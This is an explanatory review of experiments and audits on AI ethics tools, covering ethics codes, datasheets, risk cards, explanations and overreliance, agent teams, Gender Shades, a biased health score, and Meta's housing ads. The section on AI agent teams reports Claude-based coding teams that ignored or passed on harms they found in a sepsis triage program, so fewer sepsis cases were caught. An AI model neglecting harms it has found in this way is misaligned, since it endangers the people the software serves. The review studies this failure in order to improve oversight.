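Researchers can test a document or an explanation by giving it to randomly chosen people, giving others a substitute or nothing, and comparing the results. Most such experiments in AI ethics are far smaller than the Gujarat pollution trial, and they measure what people notice, write or choose in a short session.

### Ethics codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, intends its code of ethics to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half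 of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions programmers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11, for students or professionals.

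One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars cut pollution only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics would have written such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit. Suppose 40% of developers would write the cheating software without a code of ethics. With about 50 people in each group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%, but to detect a fall to 30% they would need about 356 in each. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague endorsement. In other professions, several earlier experiments found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others found no effect.

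A more promising result came from a final question that let participants mention any news stories they had recognised. None of the 19 students who named the Volkswagen scandal would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from principles. However, the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. A cheap experiment could test this properly by showing randomly chosen developers relevant entries from an incident database before they decide.

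### Datasheets and prompts for engineers

A datasheet describes the particular data an engineer is using, so it ought to be more useful than a general code of ethics. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students, an assignment with several deliberate ethical problems. In the assignment, a jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces in its shops and later to recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behavior". Boyd supplied 171 photographs, about 89% of them of white people and 71% of men. Participants had 25 minutes to plan how they would use the photographs, thinking aloud as they worked. Eleven of them, chosen at random, also received a datasheet for the photographs.

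Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. The other eight people without a datasheet all named a problem in the interview afterwards, but five of them did so only when Boyd asked directly about ethical or legal issues. These eight evidently knew enough to see the problems, but either didn't think of them or didn't mention them while planning the work. One participant ignored the datasheet and never named a problem.

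Boyd concludes that engineers with datasheets noticed ethical problems more often and earlier, meaning during the task rather than in the interview. Boyd did not compare how many minutes people took to notice a problem, because it was often hard to say when a vague unease became recognition. The numbers are also small. If datasheets had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

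The datasheet also gave some of the answers. It stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their use. Four participants first raised a problem while reading it, which is how a datasheet is supposed to work if its writer is candid. One participant took the mere existence of a datasheet as a sign that someone had probably aired the concerns already, but went on to read it critically.

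Engineers who noticed a problem did not always find a good fix. One engineer without a datasheet noticed the shortage of dark-skinned faces and planned to darken the skin in the existing photographs automatically. Another, who had a datasheet, considered doing the same but decided against it because facial features also differ. Four people, all with datasheets, considered replacing the dataset altogether. Boyd suggests that knowing where the data came from may have given them the confidence to reject it.

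In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues tried giving engineers prompts while they wrote documentation. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to a coding notebook, a file in which data scientists mix code with notes. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one, offers examples and warns the user about empty sections before export. It also links each section to the code it describes.

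Sixteen people with notebook experience took part, eight with the tool and eight without. Each received a notebook and a poor model card that did not match the code in three places. They first chose between two models and improved the card, then built another model and updated the card again. They had about 20 minutes for each task.

Three of the eight people with DocML added material on ethics, such as a note that the model used race and ethnicity, and nobody in the other group did. But the tool did not make the cards more accurate. People with DocML corrected 9 of their 24 planted errors, and people without it corrected 10 of 24.

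Because of a technical fault, one person in the DocML group could not use the tool until the end of the second task. This person was one of the three who wrote about ethics, and the only one in the group who corrected more than one error. Without that person, two of seven people in the DocML group wrote about ethics, compared with none of eight in the other group. Bhat and colleagues also concede that a laboratory is a poor place to test reminders, because they had just told everyone in both groups about model cards.

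DocML probably draws attention to neglected headings. But a card with a thoughtful ethics section and the wrong technical settings could still mislead a user, who would have no easy way to tell.

### Risk reports and assessment cards for readers

Experiments with readers have been larger. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes software that writes a risk report for a model. The software searches the risk sections of 2,672 model cards and 649 cases from an incident database for similar models and harms. A language model then adapts the results into a list of risks for particular uses, with priorities and suggested remedies. Of the 181 participants, 16 developers helped design the report, 50 compared it with ordinary model cards, and 115 used both to choose between models.

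The 50 developers had to write an email asking their manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They rated the new report higher for the range of risks it covered (4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.40) and for its remedies (4.08 compared with 3.08), and 74% preferred it. They did not find it significantly easier to understand or more relevant to the job.

The final experiment involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They first used short descriptions to choose between two models for describing photographs or subtitling speech. They then read about a real failure, such as software that had labelled a black couple "gorillas", and read either the RiskRAG report or the risk sections of the original model cards. They could then change their choice, and had to justify it. Everyone did the exercise once with each kind of document.

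Three of the researchers scored the justifications by counting the risks and remedies mentioned and grading the argument. Developers and designers scored significantly higher with the RiskRAG report, and media professionals scored higher but not significantly. Developers changed their initial choice in 82% of cases with RiskRAG and 76% with the ordinary cards.

People's confidence in their choice tended to fall after they read either document. It fell further with RiskRAG, but the difference was not significant. A drop in confidence may be healthy in someone who has just learned how a model can fail, and Rao and colleagues read it as a sign of more careful decisions. Participants' comments give this some support. But the researchers had deliberately picked models of similar quality, so there was no right answer for checking whether anyone chose better. People who have just read a longer list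 of risks will also tend to mention more risks.

Length can be a disadvantage too. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) condensed an AI impact assessment into a card with plain headings for benefits, risks, safeguards, data and contacts. They tested it on 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the American population in age, sex and race.

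The test used two hypothetical systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other. After reading each document, they wrote an email supporting or opposing the system it described. Two of the researchers graded the emails out of 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

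| Group | Average grade with the report | Average grade with the card | Time with the report | Time with the card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

These improvements are large, and people achieved them in less time. Members of the public using the card wrote better emails than compliance experts using the full report. Policymakers who require impact assessments should take this seriously, because a long report may satisfy the law and still be too hard for most of its readers to use.

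The grades measured how well people argued, though, not whether they were right. An email could earn full marks for recommending or opposing either system, as long as it was specific and covered topics such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. Those topics are also the card's headings, so anyone who worked through the card would do well. Some participants found the card too simple for a complicated decision.

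The researchers also wrote the card and the report themselves, so they did not test cards from companies that had a reason to hide problems. The Bogucka and RiskRAG teams share several members, and both tested their own designs, so an independent trial would be useful.

### Explanations and wrong advice

Many organisations have a person make the final decision to guard against an AI system's mistakes. This works only if the person rejects the system's wrong advice. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong advice and underreliance when they reject correct advice. A good explanation of the system's advice should reduce both.

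Having a person work with an AI does not guarantee better decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) lower than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat that baseline when people were better than the AI, and to fall below it when the AI was better.

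*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an updated analysis in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results, estimates the loss at 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. Better AI may explain part of the larger loss, since people lose more when they overrule a better adviser, but the difference could also come from chance or from which studies each analysis included. Both averages cover many kinds of AI assistance, so they do not isolate the effect of explanations.

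In a separate experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised accuracy but did not measurably help people catch errors. The share of correct advice that participants accepted rose from 69.9% without explanations to 74.6% with them. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

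If those rates held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would make the correct decision about 67% of the time without explanations and 71% with them. A company could fairly advertise that improvement. But its staff would still let through about six in ten of the AI's errors, and they would have been right 90% of the time if they had always followed it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the errors are, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure.

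Explanations can increase overreliance on AI. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) summarises a stock trading trial in which the AI sometimes gave wrong advice with high confidence. People followed the AI more often when it explained its advice with similar past examples than when it listed influential factors or stated a rule. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which incorrect explanations led people to trust wrong advice on difficult tasks. People most want help with such tasks and are least able to judge whether a plausible explanation is sound.

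Explanations seem to help people reject wrong advice when people can check them, when the explanations contain something people did not already know, and when people have a reason to make the effort. The evidence for each condition is uneven.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Explanations in the form of rules helped, though only one study supports this, while explanations that gave examples or influential factors had no effect. A loan officer can check a rule by looking up whether an applicant's income is below the stated limit, but can do much less with the information that income mattered a lot.

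*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, looking at whether explanations gave people new information. In one, people tried to spot deceptive writing, which is hard unaided, and all three types of explanation improved their accuracy. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped little because they added little to what readers could already see. Before launch, developers can cheaply test whether explanations are likely to help by first finding out what people get wrong without them. These results are for overall accuracy, so they don't show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice in particular.

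Raees and Papangelis found support for methods that make people think before they agree with an AI. These include giving people a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", in which the software keeps them from accepting the AI's answer too quickly, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People also check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as one in an email to their boss. But 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used simulated AI, so the results may not apply to professionals such as radiologists or benefits officers.

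There is little evidence that explanations help specialists. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined 16 explanation conditions from earlier experiments, with 1,423 people and 50,390 decisions. It compared them with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and another person settles disagreements. Separate judgment was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. For expert dermatologists, explanations were no better than plain advice, while separate judgment raised accuracy by three percentage points.

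Separate judgment costs more because some cases need a second person, but it lets the first person form an opinion before a persuasive paragraph can influence it. An organisation that relies on human review to catch errors should probably try this before paying for better explanations.

### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Accountability researchers often argue that a specific person must be responsible for a system, which was not the case with the face recognition at New York's transit authority. Teams of AI agents now do much software work, and researchers can rerun a team many times with one rule changed, which would be very hard to do with a company.

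*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight coders), all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

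No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to give up. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 people, and so missing at least half of the sepsis cases.

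Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent or from how a team behaved on another task.

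The researchers then changed how the teams worked. These are the results for sepsis:

| Change to the team | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with two models |
| Review of each agent's work, with or without safety instructions | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety | Did not reliably close the gap |
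| Making coders refer safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably close the gap |
| A written safety specification from the manager | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder named as safety lead, with power to change any file | Closed the gap with some models but not others |
| Safety lead and written specification together | Reliably matched a single agent |

The combination was also the most reliable on the news task, though an 8-point gap remained with Opus 4.6. A third set of tests, on consulting proposals, gave a similar result with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on that task.

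The cause appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the whole program less often, and when they found harm they tried to fix it less often. Instead, they kept to their own modules, ignored the problem or passed it on. Keeping to an assigned task is usually good behaviour in an agent, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the patients.

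To test this account, Srinivasan and colleagues measured how much of each improvement remained after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a repair. On average across the models, naming a safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, but only 6 points remained after the adjustment. The written specification raised it by 15 points, and 14 remained. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own work but no more likely to check the whole program.

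This is good evidence for the mechanism but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the testing and fixing at random. They also labelled the behaviour using an AI model with access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The result fits the older argument about human organisations. A written standard helped a little, a named agent with authority helped more, and making everyone responsible did not reliably help. The study used only Claude, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to people or to other companies' models.

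It also went further than the experiments on codes and documents, because the researchers ran the finished program on cases it had not seen. But a higher safety score did not necessarily mean a better program. A program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but it would be far too expensive and would treat 72 people in every 100 needlessly. The test patients also came from the same synthetic dataset as the training records, so the test did not show how well the program would work as a hospital's patients and equipment changed.

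Researchers have shown that documents can affect what people notice and how they justify a choice. But the engineers in Boyd's study spent 25 minutes on a task for a fictional jeweller, with no manager waiting for the software and no real shoppers who could be wrongly accused. To find out whether datasheets or risk reports make products more reliable, researchers would have to assign them at random to working product teams and count the errors users encounter in the months after launch.

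## Audited systems measured before and after

Without such a trial, researchers can test a product already on sale, publish the result and test the product again later. Unlike the laboratory experiments, this measures the real product. But it is weaker evidence that the audit caused any improvement, because the product may have improved for unrelated reasons. Similarly, food poisoning in Los Angeles was already falling when restaurants first had to post their grades.

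### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent photographs of faces to three commercial services and checked how well each could tell women from men. The services belonged to IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++. Any developer could rent the services, so the researchers did not need the companies' cooperation.

Men made up as much as 77% of the faces in the test sets of the time, and people with darker skin as little as 5.4%. With so few darker-skinned faces, a program could get all of them wrong and still score 94.6%. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from public pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in six countries. They graded skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. Women make up 44.6% of the set and people with darker skin 46.4%. Each combination of sex and skin type has enough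 people to calculate a separate error rate, including about 270 darker-skinned women.

They followed the computer security custom of warning a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a draft that didn't name any of them. The *New York Times* identified all three on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at the FAT* conference two weeks later. IBM had a new version ready 66 days after the warning, in time for her to show its results next to the old ones, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months.

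In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reran the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the small face-recognition firm Kairos. The error gaps below are in percentage points.

| Service | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
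| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6% |

The three audited companies narrowed the gap by making fewer mistakes on the group they had served worst. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men hardly changed because they were already close to zero. Darker-skinned women were still the worst-served group at all three companies, but Microsoft's system now made only about four mistakes on 270 of their faces. With so few mistakes, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.7%, but the fall from 20.8% is too large to be explained by chance.

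Amazon and Kairos are the nearest thing the study has to a comparison group. Neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men, but on darker-skinned women Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%. These rates resemble the audited companies' results from the year before. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows how much they had improved since. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them for particular reasons, Amazon because police forces were using its software and Kairos because it had joined the public discussion of Gender Shades. Kairos had presumably felt some pressure from the audit even without being named.

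An industry-wide trend probably does not explain the audited companies' improvement. If the whole industry had been improving regardless of the audit, Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women should have fallen by about as much as the audited companies' rates, which fell by at least 17.7 percentage points. Amazon, which was not audited, ended at 31.4%, so it would have had to start at about 49%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The worst audited service had started at about 35%, and it is hard to believe that Amazon's was so much worse.

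There is also direct evidence that the audit prompted the changes, since IBM and Microsoft both cited Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once, because each could see how the others had done. That is plausible, but a single audit of three companies isn't enough to establish which part of the procedure was effective.

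### What the face-analysis companies did next

The repeat test covered one task on one set of portraits. It left out any photograph in which a service failed to find a face, so failing to detect dark faces did not lower a service's score. The companies never had the photographs, but the published paper explained how to build a similar set, so they could have tuned their software to pictures of that kind.

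IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%, nearly five times as high. The figures differ mainly because IBM counted only answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. IBM's figure is therefore accurate only for customers who discard answers below that threshold.

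Gender classification improved, but face recognition in general was still not fair. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rate of all. NIST tested a different task from Gender Shades and included many developers that no audit had named, so its results don't contradict the improvement at IBM and Microsoft. They do suggest that the audits had not led the rest of the industry to fix such disparities, at least in matching, where a mistake can get someone arrested. *Saving Face* later found that even the audited companies had improved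 most on the task that the audit measured.

The repair also had a downside for people who had nothing to do with it. To get more varied faces, IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The people in them or their friends had posted holiday photos, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted their faces used to train face recognition.

The companies later withdrew much of what they had improved. In June 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's murder, IBM left the facial recognition market. Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. Microsoft later announced that it would retire its gender classifier in 2023, although it had been the most accurate of the five in the repeat test. The reason it gave, quoted in the Algorithmic Justice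 League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, was that it no longer wanted to offer a general-purpose system that "purports to infer" things such as gender, age and emotion.

Gender Shades contributed to these decisions, since campaigners and members of Congress cited it in letters to companies and agencies. But four years of other campaigning and a national protest movement also contributed, and the credit can't sensibly be divided among them. The withdrawals did more than the repairs to limit what police could do with these particular products, but they also ended the before-and-after testing. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped distributing the benchmark because European privacy law now protects many of the faces in it, so outsiders can't run the same test a third time.

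### A health score with the wrong target

Gender Shades measured errors from outside but could not show what caused them. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had data that outside auditors rarely get: a commercial program's inputs, its predictions, and records of what later happened to the people it scored.

American hospitals and insurers used the program to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Because this care is expensive, each patient gets a risk score to help decide who receives it. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates, and doctors decided about those between the 55th and 97th. The researchers examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

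Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The developers had trained the program to predict how much a patient's care would cost, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted cost fairly well, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally sick white patients. In this sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more.

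A simpler audit would have missed the software's bias against Black patients. The average Black patient scored slightly higher than the average white patient (52nd percentile against 50th). Black people made up about 12% of the patients and 18% of those in the care programme, so an impact ratio, which compares selection rates, would have shown no disadvantage to them. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only by comparing the scores with the patients' health. They calculated that removing it would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

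The researchers then took the problem to the program's maker, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients. The company also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, 48,772 more in total. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

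This is an impressive result for a change of target, and it needed no new kind of model. But the test used stored records, so it shows which patients would have scored higher, and no patient received any care because of it. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported in 2019 that the team was still working with the developer. People often cite the case as a success for auditing, and the audit did an excellent job of identifying the problem and tested a fix, but there seems to be no published confirmation that hospitals ever switched to the corrected score.

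### Meta's housing ads

Meta's case is better documented because a court was involved. In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook's advertising system let advertisers exclude people by race. Facebook restricted those options, but researchers then found that its software could show an ad mostly to one group even when the advertiser chose an audience with equal numbers of each. This happened because the software predicts who is likely to click.

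The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in 2019, and the Justice Department sued the company, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022. Meta settled the same day without admitting fault. It paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. More importantly, the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a system to make the audience for a housing ad resemble the people who were eligible to see it. The settlement would have lapsed and the dispute would have reopened if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets by the end of the year. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension.

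Meta called its software the Variance Reduction System. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads that could fill the space. Each ad's strength depends on how much the advertiser will pay, how likely the user is to respond, and how good Meta thinks the ad is. The new system applies a multiplier to a housing ad's bid. If too few men have seen the ad, for example, the software raises the bid for users it expects to shift the balance towards men, and can lower it for others. Meta estimates the racial mix of an audience from surnames and postcodes and uses only group totals, so the system doesn't need a record of each user's race.

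The settlement needed a measure of how far an ad's audience differs from the eligible one. For each ad,

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible share − delivered share |

where the sum runs over the groups. A group's delivered share is the fraction of the ad's showings that went to its members. Its eligible share is the fraction of all the ads shown to the target audience in the previous 30 days that went to its members, so people who use Facebook heavily count for more. (The word has a different meaning in statistics.)

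Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the showings and women get 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the showings from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the calculation uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

Meta's engineers tested the system in a two-week randomised experiment on live ads. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report that the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% was 76% lower for gender and 54% lower for race than in the control group. A version that could only raise bids produced smaller reductions of 54% and 30%. The experiment's design is stronger than that of the Gender Shades follow-up because it had a proper control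 group. But Meta was testing its own system and published only the relative changes.

The agreed targets set the proportion of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. A consultancy checked every four months whether they were met, and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports the results for ads with at least 300 showings between May and August 2024.

| Measure | Target share of ads | Share achieved |
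| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Gender variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Racial variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Racial variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, including the slightly higher ones for ads shown more than 1,000 times. About one ad in six still had a racial variance above 10%. If the 54% reduction from the 2023 experiment still held, that share would have been about one in three without the new system.

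Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had applied the agreed formula to totals that Meta supplied. Meta had proposed the firm and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse also built an artificial dataset to check Meta's sampling and the noise that Meta adds to protect privacy, and found nothing that would change the verdict. Guidehouse checked the arithmetic carefully, but it couldn't establish whether the totals were true because it ran no ads of its own.

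### What outsiders found when they bought ads

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested Meta's new system by running their own ads. They could switch the system on by declaring that an ad was about housing, and otherwise it stayed off. Because running an undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, they used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected that, with the system off, Meta would show some of these ads more to one group, such as the hair product to Black women and golf to white men.

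The researchers ran each ad for a day with a $20 budget, once with the system and once without. They drew their audiences from North Carolina's public voter file, which records race and sex, using lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black men, white men, Black women and white women. Six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender made 36 pairs.

Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the system.

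These figures are partly circular. Outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to look close to their own average. The test does show that ads for very different products reached much the same racial mix with the system on, and that they did not with it off. This is good evidence that Meta's software substantially changed the audience. It is weaker evidence that the audience was the right one, although Imana and colleagues could explain the mix by how many people from each group they had matched to Meta accounts.

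The improvement raised advertisers' costs. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. Advertisers would not have known they were paying for the correction, since Meta doesn't tell them how it has adjusted their bids. In four of six comparisons with the hair ad, fewer people in both groups saw it, a levelling down that is bad for people looking for a flat.

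The drop in reach was also avoidable. The researchers split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Few advertisers could do this themselves because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta already estimates it and could split the budget for them. Imana and colleagues don't offer this as a finished solution, since equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, but the result undercuts the claim that fairer delivery has to reach fewer people.

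The settlement's own terms leave gaps too:

- They count showings and not people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to a single woman, each sex gets half the showings, and against an equal eligible audience the variance is zero.
- A tiny campaign counts as much as a huge one. Meta could meet the 81% target for larger ads while neglecting the biggest 19%. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the biggest 19% had received 79% of all the showings. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer was not asked to check.
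- They cover only sex and race. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that the system offers no protection against discrimination by disability or national origin, or against people who belong to a particular combination of groups.

Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) promised to extend the system voluntarily to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues reran the hair ad three times under each of the housing, employment and credit labels. When they declared it as housing, Black users made up 43% to 44% of the audience. When they declared it as employment or credit, the share was 55% to 60%, not far from the 60% to 65% without the system, and variance stayed above 10%.

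Using the same software, Meta achieved much more where it had a binding target and a reviewer than where it had only made a promise. This is about as close as the field comes to isolating the effect of accountability. The evidence is thin, however, because it rests on a single ad unrelated to jobs or credit. Meta may also have been aiming for a different mix in job and credit ads, but outsiders cannot tell because it has published no targets for them.

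### Whether Meta still has to do this

The settlement has almost certainly expired. It took effect on 27 June 2022, and when the two sides agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, showed no court filings after January 2023 when it was last updated in November 2025. No extension has come to light since, and neither has any statement about whether Meta has kept the system running.

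Public updates had begun to slow before that. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five reviewer's reports, the last from October 2024 and corrected that December. The department last updated the page in January 2025.

Meta has some reason to keep the system, since the Fair Housing Act still applies to the company and it has already paid for the engineering. It also has a reason to drop the system if advertisers get 10% fewer viewers for their money. Outsiders could check whether Meta has kept it by repeating the 2025 study after June 2026. The study's 36 pairs of ads cost at most $1,440, and the voter file is public. A repeat would be one of the most useful before-and-after tests available, because it would show whether a repair made under legal pressure lasts after the pressure ends.

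### Datasets that their makers withdrew

Some auditors examine AI training data. A dataset's makers can respond quickly to an audit because they have no customers to supply, but by then other people have usually copied the data.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built 80 Million Tiny Images in the 2000s by automatically gathering pictures from the web, using a long list of English nouns as search terms. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported that the nouns included racist and sexist slurs, with photographs of people filed under them. The MIT researchers, who had not known this, took the collection down permanently and asked everyone to delete their copies. They decided against cleaning it because the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for people to check reliably by eye. Nobody can say how many copies survive. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two well-known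 smaller datasets that other researchers had drawn from the collection, stayed in use.

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 instances. LAION, the German non-profit that publishes the list, took it offline. It then removed 2,236 links that matched records held by child protection organisations, and released the cleaned version in August 2024.

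In both cases an audit led directly to a correction, and the makers did not dispute the findings. LAION's cleaning is easier to check because it involved a definite list of links that outside organisations could match, but those organisations could identify only material they already knew about. Neither correction changed any model that had already been trained. Someone who downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2022 still has the same model, whatever LAION has since removed from its list. Dataset audits therefore help future systems most, and a developer who wants the benefit in an existing system has to retrain it.

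### Repeated tests of chatbots

Repeated audits of language models are hard to interpret, even though the models should be ideal for this kind of study because anyone can ask them the same questions every month.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells data to AI developers, began monthly tests of ten leading chatbots in 2024. It takes false claims circulating in the news and asks the chatbots about each one in several ways, including by posing as someone trying to produce propaganda. The chatbots repeated the false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time in August 2025, which doesn't suggest that a year of public testing had made them more reliable.

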